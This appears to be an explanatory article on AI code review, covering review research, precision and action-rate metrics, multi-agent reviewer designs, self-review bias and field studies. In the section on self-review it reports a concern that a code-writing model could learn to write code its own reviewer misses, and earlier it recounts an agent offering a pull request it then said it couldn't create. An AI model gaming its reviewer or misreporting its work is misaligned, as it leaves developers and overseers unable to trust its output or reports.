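# AI code review: what it catches, what it costs, and how readable code affects human reviewers

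## What code review does and where an AI reviewer fits

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Michael Fagan of IBM formalized the practice in 1976 as an inspection, in which authors and reviewers sat in one room and went through the code line by line. These meetings took a lot of time and were hard to schedule, and most teams have since moved to a lighter form. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), define this form as informal, regular and based on a software tool. Reviewers now read the change at their own desks, when they have time, and attach written comments to particular lines. Some of those comments now come from an AI reviewer, which is a language model, often with tools for searching files or running code.

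### One pull request from start to merge

Imagine a news site that sells monthly subscriptions. Its program lets in anyone who has ever paid, and a developer, Ana, wants access to stop when a subscription ends. She edits her own copy of the codebase (the whole body of the program's code) and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that goes to review before it joins the main codebase. Her colleagues see it as a diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. A minus sign marks a line that goes and a plus sign a line that comes in:

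```diff
- def has_access(subscription):
-     return subscription.paid
+ def has_access(subscription, today):
+     """Return True while the subscription is running."""
+     return subscription.paid and today <= subscription.end_date
```

The new function grants access if the customer has paid and today's date is no later than the end date. Ana also updates the page that uses the function and adds an automated test, a small program that runs the function on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. Her test case is a subscription that ended last month, which should give no access. When she submits the pull request, a server runs this test and all the older ones. It also runs analysers, programs that check for fixed patterns such as bad formatting or an unused variable, and her change passes both the tests and the analysers.

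Ben, who wrote the billing code, then opens the diff. He knows that the billing system stores the first day the customer has *not* paid for in `end_date`. Ana thought it was the last paid day, so her function gives every customer a free day. Ben comments on the line, explaining what the date means and suggesting `<` instead of `<=`. Ana fixes the comparison, adds a second test for the end date itself, and uploads the new version. The tests run again, Ben approves, and Ana merges the pull request, which adds her change to the main codebase.

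Real reviews are often about this small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about nine million changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, over 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. That was unusually quick compared with earlier figures for AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft projects, which put the median time to approval at roughly 15 to 20 hours.

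### Why teams review code

Ben's comment removed a defect, and Ana learned what the billing system means by an end date. Ben learned that the rules for access had changed, and could have asked whether cutting customers off at midnight was a good idea. Two people can now answer for the code if something goes wrong. The main purposes of review are finding defects, judging design and intent, spreading knowledge of the codebase and assigning responsibility. A team can get a lot from one of these and little from another.

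Developers most often review code to find defects, which 44% of the 873 programmers and testers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed at Microsoft gave as their top reason. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments by content, only 14% concerned defects. Code improvements, such as clearer wording or the removal of unused code, were the largest group at 29%, followed by questions and answers about what the change was for. Most of the defects reviewers raised were small. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned slips of logic like Ana's, 6 concerned higher-level problems and 5 concerned security.

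Their explanation is that reviewers lack the understanding of a change that they need to find defects. Survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and interviewees said the hardest part of reviewing was working out the reason for a change. Ben saw the mistake at once because he had written the billing code. A reviewer from another team would have had to read that code first, and nothing in the diff suggested that it was worth reading.

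The 14% may understate how much review helps correctness, because a single comment about a security hole may be worth more than fifty about variable names, and a count of comments leaves out the mistakes that authors fix beforehand because they know a colleague will look. Still, there is a wide gap between what developers hope to get from review and what they write in their comments, and the evidence from Google is similar. The employee who helped introduce review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a recent review, all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable, and 2 said that the comments had found a bug.

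Much of the remaining value comes from what people learn. Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and reviewing meant that developers had seen many more files than they had edited. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also lists as a benefit the record of why a change was made, which helps whoever has to alter the code years later. Responsibility comes partly from rules. Google requires approval from an owner of the code, and managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to change the product in secret.

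Human review's modest record of finding defects has become an argument for doing without it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), by Martin Monperrus, argues that coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps to complete a task) supersede human inspection. It cites an earlier Microsoft paper's conclusion that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. If that conclusion is right, an AI reviewer that caught more bugs than people do would be taking over a job that human review does rather badly. But its catching more bugs would not mean that anyone had learned the codebase or could take responsibility for it.

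### Code that reads well and is wrong

Readability is how easily a person can follow a piece of code or text. Ana's first version is readable because it has plain names, a one-line description and a condition that one can almost read aloud. It is also wrong, but a reader could not tell that from its three lines because the fact that makes it wrong is in another file. Legibility is how easily a person can check that a model's output is correct, so if a coding agent had written this function, it would have low legibility despite being readable.

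Code can become easier to check without becoming easier to read. If the pull request description had named the place where the billing system sets `end_date`, and the tests had covered the end date itself, a reviewer could have checked the function in a minute, even though the code would be no easier to read. Similarly, an ugly function can be easy to check if it has a test for every possible input.

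*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) includes real examples of the problem from developers at a large software company. One interviewee described an AI-written change to a mail program that fixed the intended fault but broke the way nearly everyone views mail nearly all of the time. The team noticed only after the code was merged. Interviewees said that such changes may pass every test and still need someone who knows the product to spot the damage. In the study's survey, 27% of respondents said they encountered subtly incorrect code in at least half of the relevant cases, while 40% thought it had become more common since AI-assisted coding arrived and 26% thought it had become less common. These figures rely on developers' recollections, which can include only the errors that somebody caught.

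### Limited attention and large changes

This kind of checking takes concentration, and reviewers have a limited amount. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes limited attention as a recurring theme in code review research from before AI became widespread. At Google, the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. When reviewers are short of attention, they tend to focus on what is easy to see. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviewers who had commented on a change's formatting but missed its security problems.

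Large changes make this worse. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), found that at Microsoft the share of comments useful to a change's author fell as the number of files in the change rose. Sadowski and colleagues cite the same pattern from earlier research, and report that Google strongly encourages small, incremental changes for this reason. In their own data, the average number of comments rose with the size of the change to a peak of 12.5 at about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. Large changes often include mechanical edits that need no discussion, so some of this drop in comments per line is harmless. But the pattern has held long enough that small pull requests are standard advice, and it matters more now that coding agents have increased the number of pull requests waiting for review.

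A falling share of useful comments does not tell us how many defects reviewers missed. For that one needs a different measure.

### Precision, recall and action rate

Suppose a change contains 5 defects and an AI reviewer posts 4 comments on it. Each comment is a finding, meaning one problem that a reviewer reports. Three findings are correct, and each concerns a different defect. The fourth describes a problem that does not exist.

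Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of the defects present that the reviewer reports, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. A reviewer can usually raise one by letting the other fall, so either figure alone is easy to make impressive. If the same AI reviewer had posted only the finding with the strongest evidence, and that finding was correct, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 20%. If it had posted 40 findings that included all 5 defects, its recall would have been 100%, but its precision would have dropped to 12.5% and the other 35 findings would have wasted the author's time.

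Recall is also hard to measure outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the total number of defects. Companies and researchers often use the action rate instead, which they can calculate from a review tool's records. It is the share of review comments that are followed by a matching code change. If the author in the example changes the code in response to 2 of the 4 comments, the action rate is 50%. But an author may ignore a correct comment because the defect is trivial, or follow a wrong one because it sounds plausible, so a high action rate is only indirect evidence that the comments were right.

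The action rate also depends on what counts as a match between a comment and a code change. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) reports an earlier finding that Microsoft developers considered a comment useful if it led to a change within one to ten lines of it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to comments that contain replacement code. It counts a suggestion as adopted only if the new code is closer to the suggestion than to the original and survives until the merge. By that rule, code authors adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers. The paper also measured whole conversations that an AI reviewer had opened on human-written code, and 24.5% of those led to a related change with no further discussion. Both numbers are action rates from the same projects,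 but the second is about 50% higher than the first.

### Who writes and who reviews

Humans and AI systems can now each write or review a code change, which makes four combinations of author and reviewer. Zhong and colleagues counted each combination in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub. The data run from 2022 to November 2025, and the study classified each conversation by whichever reviewer commented first.

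| Author of the change | First reviewer | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 116,874 | 41.9% |
| Coding agent | Human | 6,519 | 2.3% |
| Human | AI reviewer | 154,469 | 55.4% |
| Coding agent | AI reviewer | 928 | 0.3% |

These shares overstate how common AI reviewers are on GitHub as a whole, because the researchers only chose projects in which AI reviewers had handled at least 100 pull requests. They also identified the author of each change by the account that submitted it, so code that a model wrote but a developer submitted under her own name counts as human. The true share of AI-written code is probably well above the 2.6% in the table.

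When both the author and the reviewer are human, review works as it did for Ana and Ben, and either of them may learn something. If an agent wrote the change, the agent replies to the reviewer, and these conversations were on average 11.8% longer than those between two people. In one, the agent offered to create a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create one.

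When the AI system is the reviewer, there is much less conversation. Between 85% and 87% of the exchanges it opened ended without a reply. Over 95% of its comments in those exchanges concerned defects or code improvements. When humans reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were about understanding the change, and often asked the author why she had done something. So an AI reviewer, as projects were using it in 2025, did part of Ben's job and left most of the questions about intent to him. AI systems rarely reviewed code written by agents, and in 94% of the conversations where they did, the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code. That is more like proofreading one's own work than review by a colleague.

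In all four combinations a person usually still decides whether to merge, but the need for human review is contested. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review code, and contrast it with the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project, whose guidelines require human review of every pull request. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests by coding agents on GitHub had received no human review, and that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human authors. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, however, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human changes if that developer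 counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

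## How an AI reviewer examines a change

Suppose Ana's team had an AI reviewer that checked her pull request as soon as she opened it. It would lack Ben's knowledge of the billing system, so its chance of finding the free day would depend on what it could read besides her changes, whether it could run the program, and how well the system around it separated real defects from guesses.

### From pull request to comment

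The simplest AI reviewer is a single request to a language model, containing the diff, perhaps the author's description of the change, and an instruction to list bugs. Commercial reviewers now put several steps between the diff and the comments. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewer made up of several agents, and the company's help page, *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, explains what they do.

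The agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, and each looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security holes or regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). On Ana's change, an agent looking for mishandled edge cases might flag that `<=` still grants access on the end date, possibly one day too many. A separate verification step then checks each possible problem against how the code behaves. In this case it could look up where the billing system sets `end_date`, confirm that the date is the first unpaid day, and keep the finding. If the date were the last paid day, the system would drop the finding without showing it to Ana.

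Two agents may report the same problem in different words, so the system removes duplicates. It then ranks the remaining findings by severity and labels each one as a bug to fix before merging, a minor issue, or a bug that was already in the codebase. For example, a review of a change to TrueNAS, a storage-software project, found that old code next to the change was wiping a store of encryption keys on every sync.

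Finally, the system posts an overview comment and attaches each finding to the relevant line, with the reasoning in an expandable section. If it finds nothing, it posts a short comment to say so. It neither approves nor blocks the pull request, so Ben would still have to decide. Anthropic says the average review takes around 20 minutes.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes asking a single model for more findings than it would normally give, then ranking them by severity. How many of the top findings to post depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed bug.

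### What the reviewer can read and run

A model that sees only the diff gives the fastest review. It could notice Ana's `<=`, but the diff doesn't show what the end date means, so the model would have to guess or make no comment. A model that can read the whole repository could search for `end_date` and find its meaning in the billing code. It could also check whether any other page still calls `has_access` without today's date, which would now cause an error.

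A model that can also run code could create a subscription that ends today and check what the function returns. The function would return `True`, but the model would still need to know that the right answer is `False`. Running code shows only what a program does, so the reviewer has to learn the intended behaviour from another source.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a human evaluation in which OpenAI compared designs of this kind on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The evaluation measured how many comments were incorrect, how many were high-impact, and how many the reviewer made per pull request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated the comments for correctness and importance. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments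 but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI trained for code review, was less likely than GPT-5 to make incorrect or unimportant comments.

These are a developer's results for its own product. OpenAI added repository access and execution together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Judging posted comments also gives little information about recall, because the judges don't see defects that no reviewer mentioned. The judgements of correctness are uncertain too. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that the engineers found it very hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. She had dismissed comments on her own old code, and discovered that the reviewer was right only after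 an hour's investigation.

Outside evidence also favours giving the model more than the diff. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, built a reviewer for C++ code at the video company Kuaishou and tested it on past changes that had caused the company real losses. Their system does not let the model explore the repository. An analysis program selects the relevant code first, a technique known as code slicing, and the researchers compared four ways of doing it:

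| What the model receives | Share of key bugs found |
|---|---|
| The diff alone | 23.7% |
| The smallest function that contains the change | 31.9% |
| Code that follows the variables the function assigns to ("Left Flow") | 37.0% |
| The same, plus the values that feed those variables and outlines of the functions called ("Full Flow") | 39.3% |

These figures count all the comments from a single reviewer, averaged over three runs. When the researchers kept only each reviewer's three most serious comments, Left Flow did better than Full Flow (17.8% against 13.3%). They suspect that Full Flow's longer input distracted the model. Each method also found bugs that the others missed. The order of the methods is more informative than the figures, because the percentages imply a test set of only 45 faults and the model, Llama 3.1, is now old.

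There is less evidence about the effect of running code on its own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which checkers that run code and checkers that only read it had complementary strengths and worked best together. The paper's own AI reviewers could write and run tests but still accepted many wrong changes.

### Searching widely and filtering afterwards

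Lu and colleagues measured what each step of their review system contributes, which neither Anthropic document reports for its own, similar system. Three Reviewers, all using the same model, comment on each slice of code. They score every comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how serious the problem is. The system drops any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two measures, then sorts the rest by seriousness and keeps the top few. A Meta-Reviewer merges the lists and removes problems that only one Reviewer raised. A Validator goes back to the code and scores the remaining comments again, and a Translator translates them into the team's language.

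With the Left Flow slices and five comments kept per Reviewer, the results were:

| Design | Key bugs found | Irrelevant or wrong comments |
|---|---|---|
| One Reviewer | 26.7% | 83.3% |
| Three Reviewers | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| One Reviewer and a Validator | 11.1% | 69.3% |
| Three Reviewers and a Validator | 20.0% | 75.4% |

More Reviewers found more bugs but also raised more false alarms. The Validator removed many of the false alarms, but it also rejected about a third of the key bugs that the three Reviewers had found. The researchers attribute these mistaken rejections mainly to errors carried over from earlier steps, comments attached to slightly wrong lines, limits on input length, and random variation in the scores. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but a verification step cannot recover bugs that the Reviewers missed.

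The three-Reviewer system found 31.1% of the key bugs when the researchers printed line numbers directly beside the code, compared with 17.8% when the numbers were in a separate list or missing.

Combining several reviews can also raise F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test by Zeng and colleagues on 1,000 pull requests, in which combining reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%.

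### Why refuting a change can be cheaper than writing it

All these steps use computation, but a review can use much less than writing the change did. To write `has_access` correctly, an agent has to understand the request, find the code it affects, choose an approach and get every case right. To show that the function is wrong, a reviewer needs only one failing case, such as a customer whose subscription ends today. Trębacz and colleagues similarly write that producing code often requires a broad search and many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and produces), while refuting a change needs only a few well-aimed suspicions and checks.

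This advantage is largest when the change is wrong. To be confident that a change is right, a reviewer has to rule out every plausible fault, and it is hard to know when to stop looking.

OpenAI tested how much computation a reviewer needs. Researchers there collected problems in the company's codebase that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the changes that contained these problems, using different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems. More computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

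Recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by humans, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Shared blind spots could also explain the gap, because the reviewer was the same underlying model that wrote the Codex code. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

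The test set contained only known problems, so any new defect the reviewer found with a larger budget could not be counted without further human checking. The problems also came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, so the test provides little evidence about defects that such reviewers tend to miss. Both limits could make a small budget look more adequate than it is.

Shen and colleagues used 90 harder cases, all changes that coding agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites in Python. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a check against written rules showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. The models had access to the repository and could run code.

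| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The difference was statistically supported for Opus and Haiku. Most rejections named the defect that the stricter test had caught, which suggests that the extra effort found real faults rather than just making the models more suspicious. However, AI models judged whether the rejections named the defect, and no person checked those judgments. More computation did increase detection here, and the result probably differs from OpenAI's because of the choice of defects. An AI reviewer had already found the defects OpenAI used, while these had survived a round of testing.

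For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Without those cases, the effect of effort was no longer statistically supported for any model. The study comes from developers of a tool that uses AI review to decide whether code may go forward, though they registered their plan for the Opus experiment in advance and their results do little to promote such a tool.

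### What repository instructions add

Whether code is correct often depends on facts that are not in the code. Teams can write some of these facts down in files that the reviewer reads before every review. Codex looks for `AGENTS.md`, while Anthropic's reviewer reads `CLAUDE.md` for general project rules and `REVIEW.md` for rules about reviewing. If Ana's team had written in one of these files that `end_date` is the first unpaid day, the reviewer could have compared her function with that rule.

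Teams can also use these files to tell the reviewer what to look for and what to ignore. Anthropic's examples are requiring an integration test (a test of several parts working together) for every new API route (an address where other programs can send requests) and telling the reviewer not to comment on generated code. A `CLAUDE.md` file in a subfolder applies only to that folder, so a team can have stricter rules for its payment code than for a prototype. The reviewer also flags changes that make a statement in the file out of date, which helps keep outdated rules from misleading later reviews.

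Written guidelines also change the balance between precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues shifted this balance in their models with instructions that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. But instructions include only what somebody thought to write down, and Trębacz notes that a reviewer often won't know the developer's specific intentions and still has to make some guesses.

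### Why a training-time checker makes a poor reviewer

AI companies also use automated checkers when they train models to write code. The model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A checker that is itself a model is called a reward model. Trębacz and colleagues treat training a reviewer for developers as a separate task from training a reward model.

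During training, the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and an over-sensitive checker is acceptable because no developer has to read its false alarms. The checker can also receive extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions precisely without inferring what the author wanted. A deployed reviewer usually has to work from an incomplete task description and changing conventions, and developers will start ignoring it if it is often wrong. A checker that treats every departure from its expectations as an error would particularly annoy a developer who departed from them on purpose.

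Using one model for both jobs could also damage the code-writing model. If that model is trained to pass an over-sensitive checker, it may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. OpenAI's argument is plausible and comes from experience with both kinds of model, but the post reports no experiment that gave developers the training-time checker and measured their reactions.

### When a model reviews its own code

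In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, most AI reviews of agent-written code came from the same agent that had written it. The standard objection is that the author and the reviewer will make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their errors are independent, both will miss only 16%, but if they always miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family miss nearly the same defects because they share an architecture, training data and reward signal. It adds that an AI reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself.

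OpenAI faces this problem because its code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz warns that the model could learn to write code in ways that its reviewer does not catch. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often authors act on the reviewer's comments on Codex-written and human-written code. It considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledges that the comparison is only a rough proxy.

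Part of the problem comes from reviewing code in the conversation where it was written, and can be avoided by starting a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code changes either in the conversation where they had written them or in a new one. In a new conversation, the probability that a randomly chosen working change scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own earlier message, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply, mainly because incorrect code received higher ratings. In one of the security tests, models were five times as likely to approve their own unsafe code in the conversation where they had written it as in a new one.

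Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Presenting the code in a new conversation largely avoided it. A new conversation is therefore a sensible minimum for self-review, although it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks.

Using a different model as the reviewer might help more. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution. Then either the other model or a second run of the same model reviewed the code without executing it and submitted a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

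| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own drafts, so self-review can work. Claude improved Codex's drafts more than Codex did, but Codex made Claude's drafts worse, fixing 3 failing programs and breaking 13 working ones. These results are consistent with the stronger model being the better reviewer, whoever wrote the code. The set-up may also partly explain Codex's poor result, because the reviewer had to submit a complete program each time and sometimes rewrote one that was already fine. A reviewer that only posts comments can't break working code unless someone follows its advice.

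*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined whether different models find different defects. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, each with five planted errors. A fresh Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session reviewed them with similar F1 scores (28.6% and 32.1%, not a statistically significant difference). In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57%. If their detections had been independent, they would have been expected to find about 64%, so the two models tended to miss some of the same errors.

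Some of the difference between two reviews is chance. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) warns that nobody can attribute unique findings to a model's family without knowing how much two runs of one model differ. Song measured this and found that two Claude sessions shared about 52% of the errors they found, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude and a model from another company. Two Claude reviews together found only 43% of the errors, compared with 57% for the mixed pair. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from adding a better reviewer. Song also could not check the Claude reviews against the model's original output, and the automatic scoring could count an error as found merely because a comment pointed to the right line.

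*Pramana* (2026) found that mixing model families did not help by itself. It compared groups of three reviewers that decided by majority vote whether short programs contained bugs, and every group caught at least 96% of the faulty programs. On one set of correct programs, a group of three different Claude models raised false alarms on 5%. A mixed group of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 raised them on 27.5%, the same as Haiku alone. The all-Claude group included much stronger models, which probably explains why it raised fewer false alarms. A team choosing a second reviewer therefore has better evidence for picking a capable model and starting it in a fresh session than for insisting on one from a different company.

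## Which defects AI reviewers find and which they miss

AI reviewers are most useful for finding faults that are visible in or near the changed lines. They do worse when a fault depends on how the rest of the system behaves, and their comments seldom address whether the change is needed at all. Field studies record the comments AI reviewers make on real projects and how developers respond, so they can't show which defects the reviewers missed. Measuring that requires a test with a list of known defects.

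### What developers did with the comments

Code authors act on human comments much more often than on AI ones. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, reviewers sometimes attached replacement code that the author could apply directly. Authors adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 human suggestions and 16.6% of the 88,011 AI suggestions. Quality may not explain the whole gap, because authors can ignore an AI reviewer without offending anyone. People also attached code in about one conversation in five, compared with more than half for AI reviewers, so they may have saved it for fixes they were sure of.

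In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap between AI and human comments with older tools. They chose 16 popular AI review tools in January 2025 and collected 22,326 of their comments from 178 repositories. After filtering, they compared 4,486 of these with 1,166 human comments from the same projects and period, using language models to judge whether later edits addressed each comment. Developers addressed 60% of the human comments, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on which of the four tools with enough data made them. Two-fifths of the comments from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion to act on.

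Two other studies looked at how developers responded to AI review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex in 341 Python repositories. A comment counted as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub, whether or not any code had changed. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined CodeRabbit, which by March 2026 was the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace. The study classified the replies to 31,073 of CodeRabbit's comments, 297 by hand and the rest with GPT-5.1. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3%, and brought a colleague into the discussion of the remaining 7.3%.

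| Study | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code adopted and kept until the merge | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Later edits deal with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | not measured |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) | not measured |

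The AI figures range from under 1% to nearly 73%, and much of that range comes from differing definitions. For example, an author who clicks "resolve" may only want to clear the page. The tools also improved. The share of CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures

The figures AI companies publish about their own engineers look better. Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. More of the comments on Codex's code may have been wrong, or engineers may have cared less about small faults in code they had not written.

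OpenAI's overall figure is more than twice the 24.5% that Zhong and colleagues measured for conversations an AI reviewer opened on human-written code. OpenAI's reviewer may well be better than the average tool on GitHub, but OpenAI's engineers also work beside the people who build it, and the two sources may count different changes as a match.

Anthropic reports that 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% afterwards. These figures don't measure how many of the new comments concerned real defects. Anthropic also says that its engineers marked under 1% of the findings as incorrect.

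That last figure depends heavily on how one counts comments that get no response. Among the CodeRabbit comments that drew a reply, about a third were invalid, meaning false alarms, repetitions or matters outside the purpose of the change. But CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments in those projects, and over 90% of them drew no reply. The 10,155 invalid comments are only 3% of that total. A third is probably too high for the whole set, because people with an objection are more likely to reply, while 3% is accurate only if every unanswered comment was valid. Anthropic's figure has the same problem as the 3%, because a finding that an engineer thinks is wrong but doesn't mark is counted as correct.

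### Why an action rate is neither precision nor recall

Precision depends on whether a comment is correct, while an action rate depends on what the developer did next. Developers often don't make a matching change even when a comment is correct. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that someone had answered but the developer had not adopted. In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was incorrect. In 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the suggestion counted as not adopted even though the AI reviewer had found a real problem. In another 11.2%, the developer said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no commit (a saved set of edits) that fixed it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under comments that nobody had marked as resolved, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment.

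Wrong comments that an author follows are harder to detect, because the record looks the same as when the comment is correct. None of the four field studies tested whether the adopted changes were right. Wrong advice from a strong model can do damage. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex's reviews broke more of Claude's programs than they repaired.

Action rates are also higher for comments that are easy to address. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person had resolved it or said the problem was fixed. By that measure, 75.5% of comments with ready-made replacement code were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without it. The rate was highest, at 83.7%, for a small group of comments that gave no explanation, most of them about documentation, layout or names. A company could therefore raise its reviewer's action rate by making it report more spelling mistakes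 and fewer subtle bugs.

An action rate contains no information about recall. Suppose the only AI comment on Ana's pull request pointed out a misspelt word in the function's description, and she corrected it. The action rate would be 100%, even though the AI had missed the bug that gives every customer a free day.

Merge rates are even less direct evidence of which defects AI reviewers find. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that developers merged 45.2% of coding agents' pull requests when only bots had commented, compared with 68.4% when only people had. Developers may have left the least promising pull requests to the bots, and some of those bots appear to be conventional security scanners rather than AI reviewers.

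### How benchmarks count what reviewers miss

Measuring recall requires a list of the problems in each change. Some researchers plant errors, as Song did, and others collect changes that later caused failures, as Lu and colleagues did at Kuaishou. Many benchmarks use the comments that people left on old pull requests. These are plentiful and realistic, but they include only what the reviewers noticed and wrote down.

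An incomplete answer key can make an AI reviewer's precision look too low and its recall too high. Suppose a code change has eight real problems, but the answer key lists only the two that the original reviewers mentioned. An AI reviewer posts five comments, and four of them correctly identify different problems, including the two in the key. Scored against the key, its precision is 40% (2 of 5) and its recall is 100% (2 of 2). Scored against all eight problems, its precision is 80% (4 of 5) and its recall is 50% (4 of 8).

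In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to add the valid comments that human reviewers had missed. They turned the original human discussions of 200 pull requests, from 50 popular repositories in ten programming languages, into 391 self-contained comments. Six language models then reviewed the same changes through two review systems. Eighty software engineers checked the results, with at least two judging each comment and a core team settling disagreements. This added 1,114 valid comments, for a total of 1,505. The original human reviews had therefore contained only about a quarter of the problems on the final list, and an answer key made from them alone would have counted the rest as false alarms.

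The engineers also recorded how much a reviewer has to read to make each comment. Of the comments, 754 required only the changed lines, 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required other files or information about the pull request. The table shows precision, then recall for each group. In the "diff" rows, the model saw only the changed code and the pull request's title and description. In the "agent" rows, it worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and could look up anything.

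| Model and set-up | Precision | Recall: changed lines | Recall: whole file | Recall: repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, diff | 7.0% | 50.7% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, diff | 8.7% | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder, diff | 9.4% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 9.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
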